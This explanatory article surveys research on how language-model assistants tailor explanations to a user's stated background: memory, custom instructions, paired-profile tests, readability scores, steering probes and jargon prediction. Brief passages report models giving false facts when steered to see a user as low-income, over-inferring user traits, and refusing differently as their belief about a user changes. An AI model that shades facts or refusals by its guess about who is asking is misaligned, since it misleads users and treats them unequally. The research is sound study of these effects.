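# Personalising language model explanations to a user's stated background

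## How a user's self-description reaches a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. People ask chat assistants that run on language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, to explain things like a diagnosis, a clause in a lease or a statistic in the news. Many users also tell the assistant about themselves, for example "I'm a nurse" or "I left school at 16", and the assistant may change its answer as a result. It may leave a term undefined, drop an equation or set an example in a hospital ward instead of a factory. Personalising an explanation means fitting it to what the reader already knows, rather than to their taste or opinions.

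AI companies encourage users to describe themselves. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) advises users to state their role and responsibilities, and gives "I'm a finance manager" as a sample sentence. A user's stated background is what they say about their own education, work, field or experience. A user profile is a broader category that covers any text about the user that the model receives along with the question, whoever wrote it. A profile can therefore contain sentences that the user has never seen.

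### Routes into the input

The simplest way for users to describe themselves is to add a sentence to the question, as in "I'm a nurse. What does a p-value tell me?" The user sees exactly what the model receives and can leave the sentence out next time.

Custom instructions save a user's self-description for use in later chats. In ChatGPT, users can write whatever they want the model to take into account in a settings box. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, the text applies to all chats and can run to 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the Plus, Pro and organisational plans. Gemini has a similar box, as does Claude in its profile preferences. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's Personalization Features* suggests that users list, among other things, the terms and concepts they commonly use. A nurse who filled in such a box in January for help with shift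 rotas will send the same description with a question about mortgages in June, probably without thinking of it.

With memory, the software itself records details about the user. ChatGPT at first kept a list of saved facts, and in April 2025 OpenAI's *memory and new controls for ChatGPT* announced that it would also draw on all of a user's past conversations. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* listed its sources as past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Claude used to summarise conversations after they ended, but now saves topics while the user is still chatting, as Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains. Those topics include the user's role and professional context, and memory is on by default for personal accounts, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s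 chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude leaves out health, race, religion and similar subjects unless the user opts in, but recording occupation requires no such opt-in.

Google's version, Personal Intelligence, combines past chats and the user's instructions with material from any of Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube that the user has connected. In November 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026) reported a new page that groups Gemini's stored information under headings such as background, relationships and work. Google officially limits the page to adult subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge found it working on a free account elsewhere.

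Language models store most of their memories about users without being asked. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, who had requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it. The histories held 2,050 memory entries, of which only 84, about 4%, followed a message in which the user asked for something to be remembered, stored or forgotten. The researchers found these requests by searching for trigger words, so they would have counted a request in unusual wording as automatic, but this is unlikely to explain so large a difference. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar result, with 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates made automatically. Dash and colleagues judged 84% of their entries to be directly grounded in what the user had said, so some of the rest may be wrong.

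The last route is through operators, organisations such as schools, employers or software firms that set up an assistant for other people to use. Anthropic's *Organization preferences in Claude for Government* describes how this works in one product. An administrator writes up to 3,000 characters, which the system includes in every message users send. One of Anthropic's sample texts begins "Users are federal agency employees." Only administrators can view the text, and it takes precedence over a user's own preferences. A firm that builds a product on OpenAI's models can do much the same with a system message, a block of text that the developer places ahead of the user's words. If a school used a system message to describe its users as 14-year-old pupils, a teacher who asked about genetics would get an answer meant for a pupil, with no visible reason for it.

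### Conditioning

The profile reaches the model as text, whatever route it takes. Because the text is ordinary, users can move it from one company's assistant to another's. Google's *Make the switch* tells new users to have their old assistant summarise their preferences and to paste the summary into Gemini.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, sets out exactly how ChatGPT received custom instructions in 2024. The model first received a general system message, then a second system message containing the custom instructions, then the user's question. In the second message, OpenAI surrounded the profile with text telling the model that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests, that it should quietly consider how closely the request was related to the profile, and that it should acknowledge the profile only when the two were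 directly related. Memory adds an earlier step, in which the system selects remembered information to use. OpenAI says that ChatGPT looks for remembered context when that is likely to improve a response, and Google describes a similar choice in Gemini.

The model then produces an answer conditional on everything it has received. It does so one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. If *x* is the question, *u* the profile and *y* an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the probability of that answer is

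P(*y* | *x*, *u*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*, *u*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *u*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *u*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

The profile *u* appears in every factor, so any word of it can change any part of the answer, including the choice of facts as well as vocabulary. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so an early difference can affect the rest of the answer. The wrapper is part of the input too and works in the same way. It makes some answers less likely but does not block the profile's influence. It also mostly concerns what the model acknowledges, and an answer that avoids the words "as a nurse" can still be pitched at a nurse.

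Eloundou and colleagues show that a detail irrelevant to the request can change a model's answer. They took a real user's request for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and varied only the first name in the profile. The balance between education and engineering projects shifted with the name. When they changed "5" to "some", the difference between the names vanished. The effect of a profile therefore depends on the rest of the input, in ways that are hard to predict from reading the profile.

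A self-description that can change a model's response may change it only slightly. After the initial training on text, developers train models further, partly by rewarding preferred answers. In the same study, this later training made harmful gender stereotypes roughly 3 to 12 times less frequent. How the description reaches the model seems to matter less. When the team supplied names through custom instructions and then through memory, the gender biases they measured were almost perfectly correlated (*r* = 0.97). That result concerns names, and a statement about someone's job gives a model far more information.

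### Common ground

A good reason to let a profile affect an explanation is that people adapt to their listeners in a similar way, leaving out what they believe the listeners already know. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this idea central to the study of language use. He called the knowledge and beliefs that people in a conversation think they share their common ground. Some of it comes from shared experience, such as a film two friends saw together, and some comes from belonging to the same group. A doctor who learns that a stranger is also a doctor will say "MI" without adding that it means a heart attack.

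In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to machine explanations, using a household robot as their example. The robot has put a birthday cake out on the patio, and its owner asks why. "Because it must stay cool" is true but doesn't help, because the owner already knew that. The useful answer is that the cake does not fit in the fridge. In their view, a good explanation supplies the information the listener lacks, and they propose that a machine use its record of earlier conversations to estimate what that is. The paper presents a design and an argument for it.

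They also use "common ground" more loosely than Clark did, to mean whatever both parties know, even if neither is aware that the other knows it. The difference matters for explanations because a nurse may know what a null hypothesis is, but a model can safely leave the term undefined only if something in its input indicates that she does. Old friends can draw on years of shared history and notice when the other looks puzzled. A model answering a first question may have only the words "I'm a nurse", which are evidence about nurses as a group.

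### From description to benefit or harm

Between the self-description and any good it does lie four steps, each of which can fail separately:

1. The description is true or false.
2. It supports some estimate of what the person knows.
3. The estimate changes the answer.
4. The change helps or harms the person.

An expertise level is a coarse estimate of a person's knowledge of one domain, such as novice, intermediate or expert. Familiarity is narrower and means knowing a particular term or concept well enough to follow a text that uses it unexplained. A beginner in statistics may be familiar with "average" and "control group" but not with "null hypothesis", so a model should use familiarity to decide which words to define. Overestimation means treating people as knowing more than they do, and underestimation means treating them as knowing less.

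One example question is "What does a p-value tell me?" A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. The null hypothesis is usually that there is no effect. If a drug trial reports *p* = 0.03, about 3 in 100 such trials would show a difference at least that large even if the drug did nothing. People often misread this figure as the probability that the drug does nothing.

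Suppose a user whose settings describe them as a nurse asks what a p-value is. The description may be true, or the user may be a nursing student or someone who left the profession ten years ago and never updated the settings. If it is true, it is good evidence that the user knows clinical terms but much weaker evidence about their knowledge of statistics, because some nurses have not read a research paper since college and others run trials. A sensible answer would use a drug trial as its example, define "null hypothesis" briefly and omit the formula. This would work well for nurses who don't read research and take those who run trials only a few extra seconds to read. Simplifying the answer until it is wrong would be worse. For example, "It tells you how likely it is that the result was a fluke" is short and friendly, but it is the misreading of p-values that the nurse needed to avoid.

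A user who asks about p-values and says they are a physicist probably has strong mathematical skills. A model might therefore start with probability distributions, or convert p-values into the "sigmas" of particle physics, where the five-sigma standard for a discovery corresponds to a p-value of about 3 in 10 million. This is ideal for a particle physicist, but many physicists seldom run hypothesis tests, and people who are good at calculus can still confuse the probability of the data with the probability of the hypothesis. Expertise in physics doesn't guarantee familiarity with this statistical distinction, so the explanation should still include a warning about it.

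The third person gives no background, but the model must still choose a level of explanation, which implies an estimate of what the person knows. That estimate depends on the wording of the question and the level of explanation the model defaults to after training. Without a profile, there is no risk of error from a false description, but the model has less information about the user.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, describe a pipeline that extracts attributes of the user from past conversations, selects those relevant to a new request, and writes the answer. They tested it on 550 real conversations from 50 users, with hired annotators judging the results in place of the users themselves. The models marked 20–40% more attributes as relevant than the annotators did, and in 54.6% of cases the annotators rated the personalised answer no better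 than a generic one. The requests were not limited to explanations.

### The paired-profile test

Researchers study the effect of a profile mainly through paired-profile tests, in which they give a model the same question with profiles that differ in one attribute and compare the answers. The method comes from field experiments on discrimination. In the best known of these, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious job applications under different names. Applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctly Black-sounding names. Eloundou and colleagues cite this experiment as a model for their own work.

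The test is harder to run on chatbots because the same input can produce different answers. A difference between one answer to the nurse and one to the physicist may therefore be due to chance. Gemini's "Try without personalization" button, described in Google's help pages, regenerates a reply without the profile. Any user can run a rough version of the test this way, but it still compares only single answers. Researchers have to collect many answers for each profile and compare how often a given feature appears. For the p-value question, they could collect 50 answers each for the nurse, the physicist and no profile, then count how many in each group define "null hypothesis". Comparing each profile's count with the no-profile count shows which description changed the answers, and in which direction.

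Eloundou and colleagues' measure corrects for chance. Suppose that half of all "ECE" answers concern education and half engineering, whatever the user's name. If we pick one answer to a woman and one to a man at random, 25% of such pairs will match the stereotype (education for her, engineering for him) and 25% will reverse it. The researchers subtract the reverse rate from the matching rate, which correctly gives zero here. If women received answers about education 70% of the time and men 50%, the matching rate would be 35%, the reverse rate 15%, and the net effect 20 percentage points.

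They compared only the replies to a user's first message, because a different first reply would lead to a different second question. They used another language model to judge the pairs of replies. At first it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, even when they swapped the two groups. Hiding which reply had gone to which group reduced the problem.

The method has limits that better judging would not remove. Real nurses and physicists word their questions differently, and a test that holds the question constant cannot show what a model infers from the wording. A single attribute also carries associations, as "nurse" does with gender, pay and years of schooling, and the comparison cannot show which of them changed the answer. The most important limit is that the test measures only the change in the answer. Nurses and physicists may need different explanations, so a difference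 is not necessarily a fault. Researchers would have to test what nurses and physicists know to find out whether the model's estimate was right, and show them the answers to find out whether the change helped.

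## What the model changes when it is told who is asking

If a nurse and a physicist ask what a p-value is, the model's two answers may define different concepts and skip different steps of the reasoning. They may also differ in vocabulary, sentence length, examples and analogies, order of points and total length. Because several of these can change at once, *Who's Asking?* (2025), which tests how descriptions of the user affect factual answers, gives separate scores for the difficulty of the language, the use of examples and analogies, and the match with the user's expertise.

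Definitions and skipped steps matter most for understanding, because they determine what the reader must already know. The other features mainly affect how much effort the text takes. A model can change one without the other, as two possible answers to the p-value question show:

- "The p-value tests the null. If p is low, reject the null."
- "The null hypothesis is the assumption that the drug has no effect, and the p-value is the probability of seeing results at least this extreme if that assumption is correct."

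The first answer uses short words and sentences, but it is useful only to readers who already know what "the null" is and what rejecting it means. The second defines the term in one long sentence. If a model switched from the second style to the first when a user said "I left school at 16", its answer would look easier but require more prior knowledge.

Examples can also require knowledge the reader doesn't have. The five-sigma standard helps a particle physicist understand p-values, but most other readers would have to learn what it means as well.

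Sentence order alone can affect how well people understand an explanation. In *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku and Negre (2026) gave 122 people explanations of recommendations that used the same six sentences in different orders. Participants answered 86.5% of comprehension questions correctly when the order followed the way they had written about earlier cases, 66.0% when it followed another person's writing, and 73.0% when a language model chose the order based on their own history. These explanations were short notes on matters such as price and availability. A longer argument, where each step depends on the one before, leaves less freedom to rearrange sentences.

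### What reading-grade scores measure

Researchers often describe a change in an explanation with a reading-grade score, a formula that estimates the US school grade needed to read a text. The most popular is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, give as

0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The short answer about p-values has 12 words, 2 sentences and 15 syllables, so it scores 1.5, a reading level for six- or seven-year-olds. The long one has 30 words, 1 sentence and 48 syllables, so it scores 15.0, which is college level. The formula doesn't measure whether a text explains its concepts, so it ranks these two answers in the wrong order for a beginner.

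Another common formula, the Dale–Chall score, combines sentence length with the share of words missing from a list that fourth-grade pupils know. It counts "hypothesis" as a hard word even if the text defines it. The two formulas can also rank texts in opposite orders. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) compares two language models' simplifications of biomedical texts with versions written by people. Flesch–Kincaid rated the models' texts easier, at grades 11.5 and 11.8 against 12.7 for the human versions, while Dale–Chall rated them harder, at 12.3 and 12.4 against 9.4.

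*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) checked eight readability formulas against people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. Flesch–Kincaid correlated at only 0.16 with the ratings, and the best formula, Dale–Chall, reached 0.37. Readers gave one summary, which explained that acute respiratory distress syndrome is a very serious lung disease, 4.05 out of 5 for ease, but Flesch–Kincaid rated it at college level. It also rated a medical abstract full of unexplained acronyms such as "GCDC" and "SPE" as suitable for tenth grade, because acronyms count as short words.

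Language models did better as judges, correlating at up to 0.56 with the human ratings. But those ratings were averages over several readers, so even a measure that predicted them perfectly would show how easy a text is in general, not whether it suits a nurse who has never studied statistics.

### Answers for a stated level of education

In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) used both formulas and human readers to test whether models can write for a given level of education. They generated "why" questions with GPT-4 on subjects from physics to law and history, and kept 13,392 after filtering. Four models then answered each question for adults whose education had ended at elementary school, high school or graduate school, and also wrote a default answer with no level stated. The prompt for the three levels told the models to leave out decorative words, because GPT-4 had tended to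 add details about playing in the park to its elementary answers.

GPT-4's answers had these averages:

| Measure | Elementary | High school | Graduate | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| Words per sentence | 18.4 | 19.2 | 20.0 | 19.4 |
| Words outside the 2,000 most common | 43% | 49% | 55% | 50% |
| Flesch reading ease (higher is easier) | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 | 41.0 |
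| Answers that explain by mechanism | 55% | 57% | 64% | 59% |

The last row separates answers about how something happens from answers about its purpose. GPT-4 mostly changed the length of its answers. Its graduate answers had 83% more sentences than its elementary ones, but the sentences were only about 9% longer. The measures don't always vary together. The default answers were almost as short as the elementary answers, had about as many uncommon words as the high-school ones, and fell between high school and graduate school on reading ease.

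Every average in the table rises or falls in the expected direction, but a reading ease of 50 corresponds to twelfth grade, so the typical elementary answer was barely easier than a text for school leavers. The scores also varied so much within each level that the three levels overlapped. When Joshi and colleagues converted the scores to school grades, answers for very different readers landed in the same narrow range, between high school and college. They call this "interpretation collapse".

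To test whether people could recognise the intended level, the researchers showed GPT-4's answers to 400 of the questions to raters acting as educators. Three raters judged each answer, and their majority choice matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They judged most answers to be at high-school level. For 40 questions, the researchers had also searched the web by hand for texts suited to each level, and the raters placed 79% of those correctly. The web texts had an advantage because two researchers had picked them for their level, and the style of a journal passage or Reddit post may be enough to reveal its audience.

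Raters judged some of the answers GPT-4 wrote for graduate readers to be elementary, especially when the question resembled those on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The wording of a question may therefore sometimes affect the answer more than the prompt's description of the reader does.

In a second study, adults with each level of education judged whether answers were informative to them. To count as informative, an answer had to introduce a concept that was new to the reader and connect it with something the reader already knew. For example, if an explanation of why the sky is blue mentions the "solar zenith angle" without defining it, a reader with a high-school education may find the term new but be unable to connect it with anything they know. An explanation about sunlight hitting little bits of air is easy to connect with what they know,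 but it may not teach them anything new.

Readers with an elementary education often found GPT-4's answers informative, but physics graduates found an informative graduate-level answer for only 19% of the questions. On average, the web texts were about 20% more informative in relative terms, even though Joshi and colleagues used only GPT-4 answers that earlier raters had placed at the right level. Readers did not judge the default answers, so the study cannot show whether stating a level was better than stating none. The study also relied on readers' own reports of their understanding.

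The GPT-4 version in these studies dates from 2023, but a much newer model had similar trouble. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) measures jargon, information and length separately. When the audiences ranged from college student to senior researcher, the amount of information in GPT-5.1's answers changed in the right direction only 31.63% of the time. With more widely spaced audiences, from child to expert, the figure was 51.02%, which is close to chance.

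### Profiles against generic answers

A stated school level is a simple instruction, but most user profiles contain many facts, and the model has to work out which of them matter for the question. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this problem with 100 fictional users, who had preferences about jargon, analogies, reassurance and the like. Twenty-one models answered problems from ten benchmarks under three conditions. In the baseline condition, the model received only the problem. In the discovery condition, it could ask a simulated user up to five questions before answering. In the oracle condition, it received the user's full list of preferences at the start. Language models wrote the scoring guides and rated how well each answer fitted the user's preferences.

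Li and colleagues then calculated how much of the possible improvement each model had achieved:

100 × (discovery − baseline) ÷ (oracle − baseline)

A model that scored 3.0 at baseline, 3.2 after asking questions and 4.0 with the full list would get 20. For 61 of the 210 pairings of a model with a benchmark (29.0%), the result was negative, meaning that the model's attempt to personalise fitted the user worse than its answer to the bare problem. Each result is an average over a whole benchmark, so this does not mean that 29% of individual answers got worse. The 61 negative results also varied in size. Six were within one point of zero, while OpenAI's o3 scored −50.4 on a test of logic.

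The failures were concentrated in certain models. For example, o3-mini had negative results on nine of the ten benchmarks, while its successor o4-mini had none. Most models asked too few questions, about 1.5 on average, and asking more correlated with a better fit (*r* = 0.445).

The oracle condition is closer to what happens with custom instructions, because the model is given the information directly. Fit improved there, but accuracy fell from 65.2% at baseline to 61.8%, and to 60.1% in the discovery condition. The loss was greatest in mathematics, at 12.1% on AIME competition problems, while accuracy on commonsense questions rose by 5.4%. Li and colleagues conjecture that training on mathematics rewards a narrow set of solution methods, so a model that must avoid calculus for a beginner has to use methods that were less common in its training.

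Simulated users and automatic judges are a weak point of this research. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a research assistant that infers a profile from papers the user selects. In interviews, 21 researchers who had tried it identified nine kinds of error that the team's automatic measures had missed, including profiles that overstated the user's expertise. Language models asked to predict the researchers' satisfaction did no better than always guessing the most common rating.

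Zhang and colleagues built a pipeline that extracts, selects and uses facts about a user, and had human annotators check each stage. At the extraction stage, the annotators found problems with an additional 22% of attributes when they came from real rather than synthetic conversations. More than half of the attributes they were unsure about were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from a single translation request that the user "is learning French". In another case, the model inferred from a request for a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience. This is over-inference, asserting things about a user that the evidence does not support. A later explanation might then leave marketing terms undefined for a user who has never worked in the field.

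At the selection stage, the models marked too many attributes as relevant. One small model, for example, marked "the user is creative" as relevant to a simple factual question. The models' selections also matched each other more closely than they matched the annotators', so using a second model to check the first would probably not help much. Training on human judgements raised the share of a small model's selections that the annotators also considered relevant from 27% to 61%.

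In the last stage, Zhang and colleagues gave the models only attributes that a majority of annotators had selected. Poor selection therefore cannot explain why the annotators rated more than half of the personalised answers equal to or worse than generic ones. The average rating for the strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, was slightly above neutral.

*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) got better results with much less information. Forty students asked a chatbot 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business, and rated their own expertise for each question on a five-step scale from novice to expert. The model received this rating and guidance on how to write for that level. The students rated their satisfaction with these answers 4.36 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for answers that ignored their expertise. When 16 of them returned to judge answers from GPT-5.3,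 the scores were 4.01 and 3.59. Intermediates rated the two kinds of answer almost equally, at 3.67 and 3.66.

A rating of this kind always concerns the question at hand, unlike most facts in a general profile, and here the people who asked the question judged the answer. This suggests that specific, current information about expertise is more useful than a long description of the person. But a reader can be satisfied with an answer that leaves a misconception intact.

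### An internal estimate of the user's education

Models can adjust an answer to a reader's education even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for an estimate of the user's level of education in the internal state of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. The internal state consists of long lists of numbers that the model computes at each token, and the next word depends on them.

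They first had language models write 4,500 conversations in which the user had some schooling, a high-school education, or a college education and beyond. After each conversation they added a phrase that left the model about to name the user's education, and recorded the 5,120 numbers in its state at one layer. They then trained a linear probe for each category. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

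*p* = σ(⟨*x*, *θ*⟩)

Here *x* is the internal state, *θ* is the list of weights, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The best education probes were 96% accurate on conversations not used in training.

This showed that the state contained the information in a simple form, but not that the model used it. The conversations were also synthetic. GPT-4 could not reliably tell a user's education from the text unless the user stated it, so the probes may partly have learned how language models portray people with little schooling.

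Chen and colleagues tested whether the information affected answers by changing it. They used steering, which adds a chosen direction *v* to the model's internal state *x*, giving *x* + *Nv*, where *N* sets the strength. They took the directions from a second set of probes, trained on the model's state at the end of the user's message. For each of 30 questions, they generated one answer steered towards a college education and one towards some schooling. GPT-4 correctly identified which was which in all 30 cases. With directions from the original probes, it did so in 87% of cases.

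Steering could also change the facts the model gave. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it towards treating the user as someone of low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

The team then built TalkTuner, a dashboard that displayed the model's estimates of age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the chat and let users change them. Nineteen people tried it. After six turns of conversation, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. All 19 had at least a college degree, so the study could not show how often the model underestimates or overestimates people with less schooling. Several participants found the display uncomfortable, but they strongly wanted to see the estimates and be able to change them. One noticed that answers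 became much shorter after a change to the education or socioeconomic status estimate.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that best changed it. They studied truthfulness and sentiment, but the result fits Chen and colleagues' experience with two sets of probes. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a way to learn one compact representation for both detection and change. Using it to change the model's belief about a user's intent changed whether the model refused the same request.

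Fuentes and Mueller studied expertise directly in three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They averaged the internal states produced by expert statements, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and subtracted the average for novice statements. Steering along the resulting direction raised the reading level of answers to work-related questions, and steering the opposite way lowered it. They measured reading level with the average of Flesch–Kincaid and Dale–Chall scores, which does not show whether the "expert" answers left more terms undefined.

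They also showed that an ordinary self-description moves the model's state along the same direction. When a question ended with "For reference, I am" and a profession, the expertise score was higher for a relevant profession than for an unrelated one in nearly every field. College graduates scored higher than people who had never attended college in two of the three models.

Some details that should be irrelevant, such as race, also changed the internal score but barely affected the reading level of the answers, though stated income affected both. A paired-profile test that finds two answers equally hard to read may therefore miss a difference in how the model represents the two users. Outside researchers can compare only the answers of closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, because they can't see the internal state.

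## Predicting which terms a person knows from their background

Two nurses on the same ward can differ in whether they know the term "null hypothesis", so a model can be wrong about which terms a user knows even when the user has described their background accurately. To measure how often this happens, researchers need to ask a group of people with similar backgrounds which terms they know from the same list.

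### Differences within one profession

Guo, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Jargon Identification for Enhanced Interdisciplinary Communication*, collected such ratings from 11 computer scientists, who each had a master's degree or doctorate in the field and had published between 1 and 60 papers. The researchers chose 100 abstracts from other fields that computer scientists often look up, such as chemistry and art. A language model picked out up to ten important terms in each abstract, 956 in all. The participants rated the terms from 1 (never heard of it) to 5 (a deep, comprehensive understanding), which produced 10,571 ratings. The researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as familiar and lower ones as unfamiliar.

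All 11 readers agreed on only 19% of the terms. They split evenly on another 15%, presumably six to five since there were 11 of them. If every rating had been a coin toss, all 11 would have agreed on about 0.1% of the terms and split six to five on 45%. The readers therefore had a lot of knowledge in common, but for many terms their profession still wasn't enough to reliably predict whether a given reader knew them.

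Uncertainty was greatest in fields close to the readers' own. Readers consistently marked terms from chemistry and biology as unfamiliar, and they agreed most often about terms from philosophy and business. The terms on which they split evenly came mainly from mathematics and engineering, presumably because some computer scientists have studied a lot of both and others very little. Nurses may vary similarly in how much statistics they have studied.

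These figures put a limit on what any model could predict from the words "computer scientist" alone. Suppose that a share *k* of the people who fit a description know a certain term. A model that has only the description must make the same prediction for all of them. The best it can do is follow the majority, and it will then be wrong about a share

min(*k*, 1 − *k*)

of the people. For the terms on which all 11 readers agreed, this error is zero. For a six-to-five split it is 5 in 11, or 45%. On the remaining 66% of terms, between one and four readers disagreed with the majority. Averaged over all the terms, the smallest possible error is therefore somewhere between 13% and 31%, even for a model that knew the majority's answer to every term. A more detailed description can lower the limit by picking out a smaller group whose members know more of the same things. But the ratings varied widely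 even among readers from a single subfield, natural language processing.

Some of the disagreement comes from the ratings themselves. Guo and colleagues chose ten terms per reader, five the reader had rated familiar and five unfamiliar, and asked the reader to define them without looking anything up. The results matched the ratings 81% of the time. Where they didn't, readers had usually written a definition they could have worked out from the abstract. No model could predict these ratings perfectly, because readers did not always rate their own knowledge accurately.

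People also meet unfamiliar terms in their own field. In *Personalized Real-time Jargon Support for Online Meetings*, Song, Au and colleagues (2025) asked 16 professionals at a technology company to keep a diary of terms they didn't know in meetings. They recorded 123 terms over two weeks. They assigned 56 to another field and 45 to their own, and were unsure about the other 22. An assistant that never defined terms from a user's own field would have missed more than a third of the list. Because the diaries recorded only unfamiliar terms, they don't show how much of their own field's vocabulary the professionals didn't know.

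Correctly predicting which terms a reader knows is not enough to decide what an explanation should add. Before collecting the ratings, Guo and colleagues showed ten researchers original abstracts alongside versions that a model had rewritten for them. Nine preferred the rewritten version of a medical abstract, but only five did when the subject was linguistics or psychology, which were closer to their work. They generally wanted extra explanation only for terms they didn't know. However, the 11 readers in the main study sometimes asked for an example of a term they had rated as familiar. A nurse who knows what a null hypothesis is may still want to see how it applies to a drug trial.

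### How well GPT-4 predicted the ratings

Guo and colleagues then asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to predict the ratings. Every prompt included the term and the abstract it appeared in. Depending on the condition, the prompt either gave no information about the reader or added some facts about the reader's career, abstracts of papers from the reader's field or by the reader, or examples of earlier ratings.

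The reader's subfield and a few of the reader's own papers helped GPT-4 most. The subfield was more useful than the broader label "computer science", and five papers worked better than ten. Examples of the reader's ratings helped less than the papers did, and adding more examples made the predictions worse. Guo and colleagues suspect that ratings of terms from one field interfered with predictions about terms from another. But GPT-4 also did fairly well with no information about the reader, so it matters what kind of predictions earned these scores.

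The researchers scored the predictions with F1, which combines two measures. Both depend on which answer counts as positive. Here it is "unfamiliar", which the prompt told GPT-4 to mark with a 1, so a model flags a term when it predicts that the reader doesn't know it. Precision (*P*) is the share of flagged terms that the reader really doesn't know. Recall (*R*) is the share of the terms unknown to the reader that the model flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

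F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

GPT-4 did best with five of the reader's papers in the prompt, reaching an F1 of 64.2 out of 100. Its recall was 98.7%, so it missed almost none of the unfamiliar terms, but its precision was only 47.6%, which means that more than half of the terms it flagged were familiar.

A model that flagged every term as unfamiliar would get perfect recall without knowing anything about the reader. Its precision would equal *b*, the share of all terms that are unfamiliar, and its F1 would be 2*b* ÷ (1 + *b*). We need to know *b* to tell whether GPT-4 did much better than this.

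GPT-4's results put an upper limit on *b*. For every 100 unfamiliar terms, it flagged 98.7 of them and, given its precision, about 108.7 familiar ones. There must have been at least that many familiar terms, so *b* can be no higher than 100 ÷ 208.7, or about 48%. A later study of the same ratings suggests a slightly lower limit. In *Explain Less, Understand More*, Wu, Wang and Guo (2025) trained models on readers' papers without showing them any ratings, and these models had a precision of 45.0%. Flagging terms at random would give a precision of *b*, so *b* is probably no higher than about 45%, unless the models did worse than chance.

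If *b* is 45%, the rule of flagging everything scores 62.1, only 2 points below GPT-4, which would have flagged 93% of terms. If *b* is 30%, the rule scores 46.2, and GPT-4 would have flagged 62% of terms and beaten the rule by 18 points. Precision and recall alone can't show which value of *b* is closer to the truth. In both cases, GPT-4 would have defined many terms that the readers already knew. A nurse asking about p-values, for example, might get definitions of "placebo" and "control group" as well as "null hypothesis".

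The wording of the prompt may explain part of this. The researchers told GPT-4 to count a term as familiar only if the reader knew the subject well and could describe it to others, but they counted a rating of 3, the middle of the scale, as familiar. GPT-4 may therefore have applied a stricter standard than the one used to score its predictions.

### Profiles compared with a reader's own ratings

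Wu and colleagues used the ratings to train a smaller open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They trained it with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights to a model and trains only those. For each of the 11 readers, they trained a separate version on some of that reader's ratings and tested it on terms it had not seen. For comparison, they trained versions on the same number of examples from the other ten readers, so any difference would come from whose ratings were used.

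The table gives the scores for terms not used in training. The last two columns show what the scores would mean for 100 terms if 45 of them were unfamiliar to the reader.

| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unfamiliar terms missed | Familiar terms flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (flag every term) | 45.0 | 100.0 | 62.1 | 0 | 55 |
| GPT-4 with five of the reader's papers | 47.6 | 98.7 | 64.2 | 1 | 49 |
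| Other readers' ratings | 65.5 | 63.9 | 64.7 | 16 | 15 |
| Other readers' ratings and a profile | 65.0 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 16 | 16 |
| Ratings by the most similar other reader | 68.2 | 76.0 | 71.9 | 11 | 16 |
| The reader's papers and 10% of their ratings | 75.4 | 78.9 | 77.0 | 9 | 12 |
| The reader's own ratings | 78.0 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 10 | 10 |

GPT-4 and the model trained on other readers had almost the same F1, but GPT-4 would define nearly every term, while the other model would define about half as many and leave 16 unfamiliar ones unexplained. F1 gives equal weight to needless definitions and missing ones, so it can't show which assistant would be better for a reader.

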